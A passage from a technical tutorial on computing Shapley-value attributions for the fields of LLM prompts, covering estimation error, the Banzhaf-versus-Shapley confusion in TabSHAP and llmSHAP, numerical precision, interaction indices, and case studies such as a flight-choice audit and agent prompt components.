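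The error of a KernelSHAP estimate is harder to calculate than that of an average over orders. *SHAP@k* (2023) notes that the variance of the estimates can provide confidence intervals and show when the estimates have converged. But *The Explanation Game* warns that its own confidence intervals, when applied to the KernelSHAP regression, assume without proof that the estimates are unbiased. Covert and Lee's modified version of KernelSHAP is provably unbiased. For a prompt with twenty or thirty fields, sampling orders in reversed pairs is probably easier, because the standard error needs no such assumption.

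### Reusing scores and shared opening text

Stored scores are most useful if the analyst files them under the exact prompt text, model version and settings. Two coalitions sometimes produce the same text, for instance when a field equals its reference value, and different experiments also share prompts. Mohammadi's word-level calculations for Qwen 3.8 27B on the sixteen flight questions involved 800,000 scores in principle, but only 710,524 different prompts.

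A model that processes text from left to right computes its internal results for each token from that token and the text before it, so two prompts with the same opening text need identical calculations up to their first difference. Software that serves the model can store these results and reuse them. In the hypothetical ticket example, a model without reuse processes the first and last lines eight times each, and each field's line four times. With full reuse, it processes the first line once, Policy once, Severity twice, Summary four times and the last line eight times.

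The saving is therefore largest when a long template precedes the fields. Moving the fields to the end would save more, but would change the prompt being explained. Reusing stored results shouldn't alter the scores, and Mohammadi found no difference for any of his four models.

### Subtracting the average without a field from the average with it

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) attributes a model's reply to the tokens of its prompt. The paper's text describes a sound way to estimate Shapley values, which draws a coalition size at random, then a coalition of that size without the token, and records the token's marginal contribution. The paper's algorithm instead takes the average score of the sampled coalitions with the token and subtracts the average score of those without it. Chaudhary and colleagues later adopted this simpler method for TabSHAP.

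If every coalition is equally likely to enter the sample, the subtraction estimates

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{C\ni i}v(C)-\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{C\not\ni i}v(C)=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\Big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\Big]$$

This is the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, which gives every marginal contribution the same weight. In the hypothetical ticket example the Banzhaf values equal the Shapley values, because the two rules differ only when three or more fields interact at once. Suppose that a group of fields acts only when all its members are present and then adds 1:

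| Fields in the group | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each | Sum of the Banzhaf values |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 5/16 |

With three fields, only one of each field's four marginal contributions is nonzero, and the Banzhaf value gives it a weight of one quarter, so the Banzhaf values don't have to add up to the total. They can also rank fields differently from Shapley values. A fourth field that always adds 0.3 ranks below the other three by Shapley value (0.30 against 0.33) and above them by Banzhaf value (0.30 against 0.25).

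TabSHAP's subtraction also adds avoidable noise. The averages with and without a field come from different coalitions, which also differ in their other fields. Sampling joining orders instead compares two prompts that differ in only one field, so a field that never affects the score gets exactly zero in every sample. TabSHAP uses at most 800 coalitions, so each average covers about 400 at most. If the similarity scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 (a hypothetical figure), a field with no effect would still typically get a credit about 0.02 above or below zero.

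### TabSHAP's leave-one-out coalitions and rescaling

Both methods also score every coalition that lacks exactly one field, regardless of the random draw. If the sample contains only these coalitions, a field's credit is $\tfrac{n}{n-1}$ times the difference between its left-out effect and the average left-out effect. These credits sum to zero, so at least one is negative unless all the left-out effects are equal. With the log-odds of the hypothetical ticket example, Policy would get 0.3, Severity 0.6 and the Summary −0.9, although the Summary raises the score in every coalition it joins.

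The distortion is much milder in TabSHAP's experiments. The income data has 14 fields, so the sample has 14 leave-one-out coalitions and 786 random ones. Coalitions that lack only one field tend to score high, and 13 of the 14 contain any given field, which slightly raises the average score of the coalitions with that field. If the leave-one-out coalitions scored 0.95 on average and the random ones 0.70, a field with no effect would get a credit of about 0.007. Most of this increase is common to all fields, so it disappears when Chaudhary and colleagues subtract the lowest credit from the rest.

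That subtraction and the rescaling to a total of 1 also create problems. Suppose the credits before this step are −0.5, 0 and 1.0. Afterwards they are 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The first field reduced similarity to the complete prompt's output, but its credit no longer shows this. The second field now has a quarter of the credit, though its credit was 0 before. The total is 1 for every prompt, whether the fields changed the output a lot or hardly at all, so the credits can't show on which tickets the fields mattered most. If all credits are equal, the rescaling divides zero by zero.

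Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested how well small samples reproduce what they call the true Shapley values. Agreement stayed roughly stable even when the sample contained almost nothing but the leave-one-out coalitions. They don't state how they calculated the true values. If they applied their own algorithm to every coalition, the test measured agreement with something close to the Banzhaf value. An analyst who wants Shapley values can instead sample joining orders or fit the KernelSHAP regression to the coalitions already scored.

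### Three sources of error

| Source of error | When it occurs | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled orders or coalitions | The analyst doesn't score every coalition | More orders, reversed pairs, or an exact calculation |
| Random model outputs | The score depends on sampled replies or sampled reasoning | More replies per prompt |
| Numerical precision | The model's arithmetic is rounded | More precise arithmetic, and settings that make scores repeatable |

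Reducing one of these errors doesn't necessarily reduce the others. If the analyst stores one noisy score per prompt, averaging over a million joining orders gives nearly the exact Shapley values of those noisy scores. The standard error from sampling orders is then close to zero, but the error from the replies is unchanged. If every order draws new replies instead, the spread between orders reflects both errors, so the standard error covers both.

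Storing the scores is usually still the better plan, since the analyst can calculate how their errors carry over. If each stored score has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, an exactly calculated Shapley value has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{n}\sqrt{2\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}}$$

This standard error is $0.75\,\sigma$ for three fields and $0.28\,\sigma$ for eight. With a hundred replies for each of the eight prompts in the hypothetical ticket example, Policy's value of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.18. With eight fields, 82% of the variance in a field's value comes from its contributions when it joins first or last. Across all eight fields, these contributions depend on only 18 of the 256 prompts: the reference prompt, the complete prompt, and those with exactly one field present or one absent. Extra replies reduce the error most when they go to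 these 18 prompts.

### llmSHAP's variants

*llmSHAP* compares four ways of computing attributions when replies are random. The standard variant calls the model again each time the formula needs a coalition's score, while the cached variant calls it once per coalition and stores the result. The sliding-window variant computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring fields at a time, with all other fields present, and averages each field's values over the windows that contain it. The counterfactual variant reports only how the score changes when each field alone is left out of the full prompt.

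| Variant | Model calls for ten fields | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10,240 | no | yes | yes |
| Cached | 1,024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window of three | 64 | no | no | yes |
| Counterfactual | 11 | no | yes | yes |

The "yes" entries for symmetry and the null player property apply only to the measured scores. When replies are random, a field that has no effect on the model's output distribution will still change some measured scores by chance, so its credit will usually differ from zero. *llmSHAP* acknowledges that these guarantees are conditional. It leaves out additivity because it never combines games.

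The sliding-window and counterfactual shortcuts also lose accuracy when nothing is random. In the hypothetical ticket example, a sliding window of two fields gives Policy 0.7, Severity 1.4 and the Summary 0.9, which sum to 3.0 instead of 3.2. The counterfactual values are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.2, which sum to 2.4. The window values also depend on which fields are next to each other in the prompt, so two fields with identical effects can get different credit.

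*llmSHAP* reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1-mini diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, with each symptom as a player. The score was the similarity between each reply and the reply to the full list. The cached variant agreed most consistently with the standard one, the counterfactual variant fluctuated most, and the sliding window fell in between. Some of the disagreement may have come from the standard variant, which served as the benchmark, because its replies were also random. These results give no reason to prefer the standard variant in practice, since it needs ten times as many calls as the cached one for ten fields and doesn't preserve the total.

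### Numerical precision

Reading probabilities directly from a model removes the randomness of sampled replies, but computers store logits with limited precision. Mohammadi's appendix on measurement treats two consequences separately. The first is that the same prompt may get different scores. Qwen 3.8 27B's log-odds changed by up to 0.25 when he grouped prompts differently for processing, and by up to 0.31 when he restricted the model to the two answer letters. The changes were below one millionth for the other three models, which, unlike Qwen, he could configure so that a prompt's score didn't depend on the others processed with it.

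A Shapley value averages many scores, so a difference of 0.31 in one score doesn't mean that the value is off by 0.31. But the errors may not cancel, especially if many orders reuse the same stored score. A difference of 0.2 log-odds in a single comparison between two Qwen prompts is weak evidence that the field matters.

The second consequence is that scores move in steps, even when they are repeatable. At least 95% of Muse Glimmer's scores for the flight questions with masked words lay on a grid with a spacing of 1/16. Qwen's grid had the same spacing, while the spacing was 1/32 for Gemma 4 12B and 1/128 for Gemma 4 31B. The log-odds are the difference between two logits, so if the logits are rounded, the log-odds are too.

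In Mohammadi's list of alone and left-out effects for Muse Glimmer, all those for wording and formatting edits are multiples of 0.125, rounded to two decimals, such as 0.38, −0.12 and 0.25. Some of those for single words are multiples of 0.0625 instead, such as 0.06 and −2.31. The appendix explains why there are steps but doesn't discuss the 0.125 spacing. The spacing probably comes from the 16-bit number format of the model's weights, if the logits use it too. That format can represent numbers between 8 and 16 only in steps of 1/16, and numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 1/8. Logits between 16 and 32 for the edited prompts would therefore produce the pattern, but Mohammadi doesn't report the logits.

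The steps matter for small effects. Four invisible characters raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, a change of 0.375 in log-odds, or only three steps of 0.125. A reported effect of 0.00 may be a real effect too small to move the score to the next step. Shapley values can fall between the steps because they are averages, but their extra decimals don't make the underlying scores more precise. Before starting, an analyst can check repeatability by scoring a few prompts several times in different batches, and find the step size by listing the differences between scores.

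### Software

Captum, an open-source library for PyTorch models, can run this kind of attribution. The analyst supplies a template with slots, the text of each field, and a replacement for each absent field. Captum scores the log-probability of a chosen reply and can also report values for its individual tokens. To divide the log-odds between two answers among the fields, the analyst runs Captum once for each answer, adding the fields in the same orders both times, and subtracts one set of values from the other.

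Captum's sampling method averages over 25 random joining orders by default. If the standard deviation is 1.5 log-odds, the standard error is 0.3, so the default is too low for most purposes. Its exact method goes through every joining order instead of every coalition. Eight fields have 40,320 orders but only 256 coalitions, so a short program that follows the four steps above is much faster. Captum also includes KernelSHAP.

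The SHAP library, which grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, offers KernelSHAP as well as an exact method and a sampling method that runs each order forwards and backwards. The shapr package implements KernelSHAP with paired sampling and the corrected weights, but it is designed for statistical models with numerical or categorical inputs. *llmSHAP* comes with an open-source implementation of its four variants.

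It helps to run any program first on a game with known values. A correct program should return 0.7, 1.6 and 0.9 for the ticket example, but so would a program that computes Banzhaf values. A game in which three fields add 1 only when all are present distinguishes the two, because a correct program gives each field 1/3 and a Banzhaf program gives each 1/4.

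## Reading the values when fields interact

An exact Shapley value can still mislead, because it averages marginal contributions that may differ widely. In the hypothetical ticket example, Severity's value is 1.6, but adding the field raises the score by 0.6 to 2.6, depending on which other fields are present. Two of these contributions are worth printing beside every Shapley value. An exact calculation already includes them, and after sampling, computing them takes at most two extra prompts per field.

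### Alone and left-out effects

The alone effect of a field is the change in score when the analyst adds only that field to the reference prompt, $v(\{i\})$. The left-out effect is the score that the complete prompt loses when the analyst removes the field, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$. These are the field's marginal contributions when it joins first and when it joins last. For the hypothetical ticket:

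| Field | Alone effect | Left-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Severity | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Summary | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Only the Shapley values, in the last column, add up to the gain of the complete prompt. But for a manager who wants to delete the Summary line from this prompt, the relevant number is the left-out effect of 0.2, not the Shapley value of 0.9. If some of the company's tickets contain only a summary, the relevant number for those tickets is the alone effect of 1.6.

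If the fields didn't interact, each field's alone effect, left-out effect and Shapley value would be equal. In the ticket, each Shapley value is halfway between the other two, but only because no more than two fields interact at once. If three fields add 1 when all are present and nothing otherwise, each has an alone effect of 0, a left-out effect of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/3, rather than the halfway value of 1/2.

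### Interaction terms

The proof that Shapley's rule is unique writes a game as a sum of simple games, one for each group of players. The multipliers in that sum measure the interactions. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, give the formula for the term of a group $D$:

$$I_D=\sum_{C\subseteq D}(-1)^{|D|-|C|}\,v(C)$$

For a single field the term is just its alone effect. For a pair it is the joint gain minus the two alone effects, and for three fields it is whatever the single fields and pairs leave unexplained. In the hypothetical ticket example:

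| Group | Calculation | Interaction term |
|---|---|---:|
| Policy, Severity | 3.0 − 0.4 − 2.0 | +0.6 |
| Policy, Summary | 2.0 − 0.4 − 1.6 | 0 |
| Severity, Summary | 2.2 − 2.0 − 1.6 | −1.4 |
| All three | 3.2 − (3.0 + 2.0 + 2.2) + (0.4 + 2.0 + 1.6) | 0 |

The gain of any coalition is the sum of the terms whose members are all present. The Shapley value divides each term equally among its members:

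$$\phi_i=\sum_{D\ni i}\frac{I_D}{|D|}$$

Policy therefore gets $0.4+0.3=0.7$ and Summary gets $1.6-0.7=0.9$. The left-out effect instead includes the whole interaction term for every field involved, so Severity's is $2.0+0.6-1.4=1.2$. The first two columns of the earlier table don't add up to the total because the alone effects omit the interactions, which sum to −0.8, and the left-out effects count them twice.

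The symmetry requirement splits the +0.6 equally between Policy and Severity. The eight scores do not show that each field caused half of it. An analyst who thinks the rule in Policy deserves more credit than the fact in Severity that triggers it has to argue for that on other grounds.

The interaction terms also depend on the output score. On the log-odds scale, the term for Policy and Severity is 0.6, so the two fields reinforce each other. On the log-probability scale for E, the term is −0.07, because log-probabilities can't rise above zero. An analyst who claims that two fields reinforce each other should therefore state the scale.

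Interaction terms are noisier than Shapley values because they add and subtract scores instead of averaging them. With a hundred sampled replies for each hypothetical ticket prompt, the +0.6 interaction term has a standard error of about 0.5, compared with about 0.18 for Policy's Shapley value.

Some studies use "interaction" for a single residual. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which varies the format, persona and urgency of coding prompts, defines its three-way interaction as the actual result minus the sum of the baseline and the three effects measured in isolation. In the ticket, one pair of fields reinforce each other and another pair overlap, but the residual is −0.8, which would suggest that the fields mildly interfere with one another.

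### Complementarity, redundancy and cancellation

Fields are complementary when their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Policy and Severity are complementary, so Policy's left-out effect (1.0) is larger than its alone effect (0.4). In extreme cases, such as "costs" and "$200", all the credit comes from the interaction.

Redundant fields have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction of −1.4 between Severity and the Summary means that most of either field's contribution disappears once the other is present. When two fields are completely redundant, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's two-input model, leaving out either one alone has no effect. Duplicating a field also dilutes the Shapley value of each copy.

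The meaning of the interaction term's sign depends on the signs of the fields' separate effects. If two fields each lower the score by 1 and together also lower it by 1, they are redundant, but their interaction term is +1. Redundancy in the scores also does not prove that the fields share information. A model's score may change less in response to further evidence when the evidence it already has strongly supports one answer.

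Cancellation is harder to notice. Mohammadi gives a hypothetical case with two edits, where the log-odds are −1 with neither edit, 1 with either one, and −1 with both. Each edit adds 2 if it joins first and subtracts 2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is zero. A null player also gets zero and can be deleted harmlessly, but removing one of these edits from the complete prompt raises the log-odds from −1 to 1 and reverses the answer.

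Here the analyst can see the problem from the alone effect of +2 and the left-out effect of −2. With three or more fields, these two effects may not reveal it, because the large contributions can all occur when the field is added neither first nor last. The analyst can catch these cases by also reporting each field's smallest and largest marginal contributions, or the standard deviation across sampled orders. In Mohammadi's data for one flight question, the label "A:" has a Shapley value of only −0.12 for Muse Glimmer, but the reported standard error implies that its contributions had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3.

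### Mohammadi's flight-choice audit

Mohammadi's study shows how far the three measures can diverge in real models. His sixteen flight questions cover every combination of price ($200 or $350) and duration (2 or 5 hours) for two flights, A and B. Two similar sets cover hotels and smartphones. He ran them all on Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. The output score is the log-odds of A against B, so positive values favour A. Most of his examples come from question 7, in which Flight A costs $200 and takes 5 hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes 2 hours.

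He uses two games on these questions. The edit game divides the combined effect of eleven changes among them. Ten are changes to wording and formatting, and the other, which ought to matter, switches Flight A's price to its other level. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit in absolute value than the price change on half of the flight questions. For both Gemma models, the price change received more than all ten edits together on three quarters of the questions. But this compares ten players with one. Muse Glimmer's median Shapley value for the price change was 1.51 in size, and no single edit had a median above 0.33.

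The edits also changed the effect of the price. On question 7, raising Flight A's price moved Muse Glimmer's score by −3.25 with the original wording and by −2.50 after all ten edits. Treated as one player, the edits therefore have an interaction of +0.75 with the price. At the original price, their Shapley values sum to about 0.50, which is enough to change the more likely answer from B to A. At the higher price, the interaction brings the edits' total effect to about 1.25.

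The word game has 49 players and replaces absent words with underscores. On question 7, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of Muse Glimmer's credit, with a 95% interval of 9.8% to 12.4%.

| Word | Alone effect | Left-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $200 (Flight A) | 0.25 | 1.88 | 0.19 |
| 5 hours (Flight A) | 0.25 | −1.94 | −0.20 |
| $350 (Flight B) | −0.25 | 1.50 | −0.03 |
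| 2 hours (Flight B) | 0.06 | −2.31 | −0.37 |
| "or" in the instruction | −0.12 | −3.06 | −0.72 |
| "B." in the instruction | −4.94 | −2.00 | −1.30 |

Flight B's price has a Shapley value of almost zero, slightly favoring B. In the complete question, however, the price pushes the answer towards A by 1.50, as a high price should. The Shapley value is small because it also averages over prompts in which most words are underscores, where "$350" alone means little. For example, if an effect of 1.50 required nine other words to be present, all ten words would share it equally, and it would add only 0.15 to the price's Shapley value.

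A model can use the prices even when the share is low. On the ten flight questions where one flight was better on at least one attribute and worse on neither, all four models gave the better flight a probability above 0.9. The share is a fraction of the difference between the model's output on the question and its output on a page of underscores, and much of that difference comes from having a readable question. The share stayed below half when Mohammadi tried other placeholders, though coarser groupings raised it.

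The three measures agreed better when every version of the prompt was a complete question. Across the twelve combinations of model and product, the median rank correlation between Shapley values and left-out effects ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 for edits and from 0.46 to 0.62 for words. The median correlation between Shapley values and alone effects ranged from 0.59 to 0.81 for edits and from 0.10 to 0.51 for words. This is a reason to prefer intact prompts as references where the research question allows it.

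#### A framing cue and a persona

Mohammadi also inserted "only" before the cheaper price, a cue meant to make a price look small. On question 7 at the original wording, it raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. He then tested it on all 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce. "Only" raised the probability in 347 of them, left it unchanged in 248 and lowered it in 429. These effects mostly cancelled, so its Shapley value was 0.03. A different cue, "as much as" before the higher price, lowered the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in all 1,024 wordings, the opposite of the expected effect.

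A persona can have a large effect and still get little credit. The sentence "You are a consumer" reduced Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, a change of about 2.1 log-odds, but received only 1.0% of the prompt's credit. With the persona, the share of the question's credit that went to prices and travel times rose from 21.2% to 33.5%. The persona seems to work mainly by changing how the model responds to the other words, so its own share is a poor estimate of the effect of removing it.

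The study has no human respondents, so it can't show whether a model's flight choices resemble people's. The credit assigned to a price doesn't measure willingness to pay. Nor is it a mistake for the instruction to receive credit, since without an instruction there would be no answer to score. Mohammadi also makes no claim about why a model responds as it does. Any two models with the same output scores would have the same Shapley values, even if their architecture or training differed.

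### Reporting pairs and larger groups

A game with ten fields has 1,013 interaction terms, which is too many to print. Interaction indices report only single fields and groups up to a chosen size, usually pairs, and distribute the larger interactions among them. They start from the interaction of a pair when a coalition $C$ of other fields is already present:

$$\Delta_{ij}v(C)=v(C\cup\{i,j\})-v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C\cup\{j\})+v(C)$$

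For Severity and the Summary, this quantity is −1.4 with or without Policy. When three or more fields interact at once, it varies with $C$, and each index averages it differently.

The oldest index, the Shapley interaction index, dates from 1999. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes it as an average over joining orders that drops the efficiency requirement, so its values needn't sum to the total. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) defined an index that restores this requirement. If pairs are the largest groups, their index gives each field the effect it has when added alone. It gives each pair the interaction measured with only the fields that joined before either member, averaged over all orders. With a maximum group size of one, it reduces to the Shapley value, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. A third index, the n-Shapley values,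 keeps the 1999 index for the largest groups and adjusts the values of smaller groups so that all the values sum to the total.

The differences show up in a game where three fields add 1 only when all are present:

| Index, with pairs as the largest groups | Each field | Each pair | Sum of all six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
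| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

In this game, no pair of fields changes the score without the third, yet every pair has a positive interaction under all three indices. The −1/6 is only a correction that makes the values add up to the correct total, and it doesn't mean that a field lowers the score.

Two indices can give the same interaction opposite signs. Suppose a pair's interaction is −0.4 without a third field and +0.6 with it. The Shapley interaction index weights the two cases equally and gives +0.10, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives the second case a weight of one third, for a result of −0.07. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes a game with diminishing returns where both of these indices give a positive or zero interaction and two indices based on the Banzhaf value give a negative one. It also criticises the Shapley–Taylor index for scoring a single field by its effect when no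 other field is present, which ignores what the field does in larger coalitions.

For the ticket, all of these indices agree on the pairs. Printing the Shapley values 0.7, 1.6 and 0.9 beside the interactions +0.6 and −1.4 counts the interactions twice, because the Shapley values already include them. With few fields, it is simpler to print two values of $\Delta_{ij}v(C)$ for each pair, one with all other fields absent and one with all of them present. If the two values differ, the pair is part of an interaction among three or more fields.

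*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), a study of adjectives in prompts, uses a more intuitive measure, which keeps one player always present and recomputes the Shapley values of the others. With Severity always in the hypothetical ticket prompt, Policy's value rises from 0.7 to 1.0 and the Summary's falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Each change is half the interaction with Severity, because the original values already include the other half.

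Regression can also produce these interaction terms. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) codes each component as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and multiplies the codes to represent components that occur together. If the regression includes every possible product, its coefficients are exactly the interaction terms above, and its intercept is the score of the reference prompt. The coefficients depend on the coding. With +1 for present and −1 for absent, the coefficient for Policy and Severity would be 0.15 instead of 0.6.

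Sometimes the analyst only wants to know which few parts of a prompt jointly produced a reply. *JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a probabilistic algorithm to search for the combination of prompt texts that influences the whole reply. A joint search can find a pair of fields with a larger combined effect than the top two in a ranking. In the ticket, Severity and Policy have the largest left-out effects, and removing both lowers the score by 1.6. Removing Severity and the Summary lowers it by 2.8, because neither can then stand in for the other. Unlike a Shapley attribution, such a search doesn't divide the total among the fields.

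### Five agent components in every combination

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five blocks of text that developers add to an AI agent's system prompt: Planning, Tool Use, Memory, Structured Reasoning and Reflection. These blocks are the players, and they resemble fields. The outcome is the score of the agent's final answers on question sets rather than the probability of a particular answer, so a positive value means that a block helped the agent answer correctly. The main test used Llama-3.1-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. The score, F1, measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

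| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA (F1) | Shapley value, GSM8K mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tool Use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured Reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Tool Use holds 70% of the credit on HotpotQA in absolute value. But its text also contains the command for submitting an answer, so removing Tool Use also removed that command, as Liu acknowledges. This makes Tool Use look more valuable than its search function alone would. Treating the answer instruction as a field causes the same problem.

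Over ten runs, Tool Use alone averaged 0.233 and all five components together averaged 0.177. The gap was smaller or absent with stronger models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, every combination tested scored between 0.395 and 0.398.

Much of the apparent cancellation between Reflection's positive and negative contributions was probably noise. In the single run that covers all 32 combinations, its alone effect is 0.003, its left-out effect is 0.000 and its Shapley value is 0.004, yet its contributions range from −0.072 to +0.107. Liu also repeated some combinations ten times. In the averages of those runs, adding Reflection to Tool Use still lowers F1, by 0.040, but its largest positive contribution, to Planning, Tool Use and Structured Reasoning, falls from +0.107 to −0.011.

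The same caution applies to the largest interaction Liu reports, a three-way term of +0.175 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.352) among Tool Use, Structured Reasoning and Reflection. Liu calls this result exploratory. (The abstract names Retrieval instead of Structured Reasoning, but the experiment has no such component.) Structured Reasoning and Reflection each lower the score when added to Tool Use, but lower it much less when added together. With Tool Use present, the interaction between the other two is 0.126 in the single run and 0.045 in the ten-run averages. The ten-run table omits the combinations without Tool Use, which are also needed to calculate the three-way term.

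Liu also fitted a regression without interactions, which explained 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores. Adding all the pairs made its predictions for held-out combinations worse. Neither result shows that interactions are unimportant. Most of the variance is the gap between combinations with Tool Use, which all scored at least 0.142, and those without it, which scored at most 0.099. The regression with pairs also has sixteen coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from 32 noisy scores.

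### Interactions under small template changes

All the values so far come from one template. Qin and colleagues tested how much interaction terms change when the template changes. They gave 50 open-weight models multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, using five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The players were the words of the question and its options, and the output score was the log-odds of the correct answer against everything else.

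In one example, the model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its reply from the correct "dogs" to "chickens". The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Across the data, when two templates produced different answers, about half of the larger interactions reversed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and their approximate size. Qin and colleagues call an interaction unstable if it changes sign, doubles or halves. By that definition, most of the larger interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the fields in the same way.

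Their summary measure averages the difference between an interaction's two values, divided by their mean absolute size. It is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction reverses its sign. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, whereas an interaction that kept its sign but grew fourfold would score 1.2. Instruction-tuned models, larger models, models without a mixture-of-experts design, and prompts with worked examples had lower scores. The reductions came mostly from interactions among few words, which were already the most stable, while interactions among many words remained highly unstable.

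Qin and colleagues take this as evidence that models represent complex patterns unreliably, but arithmetic may explain part of the result. An interaction among $k$ words combines $2^k$ scores. If a new template shifted each score independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the interaction would shift by about $2^{k/2}\sigma$, or $2\sigma$ for a pair and $16\sigma$ for eight words. Their method for extracting interactions is more elaborate than the formula above and may reduce this effect, but large groups would look less stable than small ones even if the model treated them alike.

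Shapley values should be steadier than the terms they combine, because they average over scores and opposite changes can cancel. Qin and colleagues don't report Shapley values, so we don't know how much steadier they are. An analyst could test this for the ticket by changing the template's punctuation and scoring the eight prompts again.

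## Fields that cannot be treated as independent

Dependence is a relation between fields that holds however a model responds to them. For example, the Summary of a ticket repeats its severity, a code means nothing without its definition, and a ticket can't have two severities at once. Interactions, by contrast, are properties of the model's response, so an analyst can discover them only by running the model.

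Fields can be statistically dependent without interacting in the model, or the reverse. In the hypothetical ticket example, the company sends the same Policy with every ticket, so knowing the Policy doesn't help predict a ticket's Severity, but the two fields still interact. A customer's country and time zone are closely related, but they don't interact in a model that ignores both.

*SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022), a review of 41 methods, states that SHAP treats features as independent. The analyst introduces this assumption before applying the Shapley formula, by building a prompt for every combination of fields and treating all of those prompts as sensible. The formula itself does not assume independence.

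| Dependence | Example | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields carry the same information | Severity and Summary | Removing both costs far more than the two left-out effects combined | Merge them, or report the joint removal |
| Some values rarely occur together | Severity 4 beside a report of a total outage | Scores unlike those of real tickets | Copy absent fields from one ticket, or fill them to match |
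| One field needs another | A code and the rubric that defines it | Prompts that refer to missing text | Let the required field join first |
| Values exclude one another | Two alternative instructions | No prompt can contain every player | Compare one alternative at a time |
| A field's effect depends on its place | Policy before or after the data | Values change when fields swap places | Repeat the analysis over text orders |

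### Redundant fields share credit

Without the Summary, Severity in the hypothetical ticket example adds 2.0 if it joins first and 2.6 if it joins after Policy, so its Shapley value is 2.3. Policy's value is 0.7, which brings the total to 3.0. Adding the Summary back raises the total only to 3.2 but lowers Severity's value to 1.6. The Summary's own value is 0.9, of which 0.2 is new gain and 0.7 is credit that Severity had before. Severity loses this credit even though the scores for the four combinations of fields that exclude the Summary stay the same.

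Exact copies can dilute the values much further. If ten fields all reveal the severity, and any one of them adds 2 while the rest add nothing more, each gets 0.2. An analyst who discarded every field with a value below 0.5 would discard all ten.

A copy also changes the credit of fields it has nothing to do with. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, work through a case with a field A, a field B and an exact copy of B called C. Writing $\Delta(A,B)$ for the marginal contribution of A when B is already present, they get

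$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\Delta(A,\emptyset)+\tfrac23\Delta(A,B),\qquad \phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac13\Delta(B,\emptyset)+\tfrac16\Delta(B,A)$$

Without the copy, all four fractions would be one half. With it, A joins before both copies in only a third of the orders, so its effect when B is already present gets more weight. Suppose the hypothetical ticket had a "Priority: 1" line in place of the Summary, and the model treated that line as an exact copy of Severity. Policy would rise from 0.7 to 0.8, and the two copies would get 1.1 each, or 2.2 in total instead of 2.3.

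Kumar and colleagues conclude that if B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking field that always matches it, two auditors can get different Shapley values for the same model just because only one of them counted C as a player.

An easy test for this symptom is to remove both fields at once. Removing Severity and the Summary together lowers the hypothetical ticket's score by 2.8. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, found a similar pair of units in an agent skill, a reusable document of rules, examples and scripts for an AI agent. Removing either unit alone barely affected the agent's success at spreadsheet tasks, but removing both clearly reduced it.

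Whether to merge redundant fields depends on what the analyst wants to know. A merged player measures how much the severity affects the model's output, wherever it appears in the prompt. Separate players are appropriate for questions about individual lines, as long as the report also gives the effect of removing those lines together.

### Combinations that no real ticket contains

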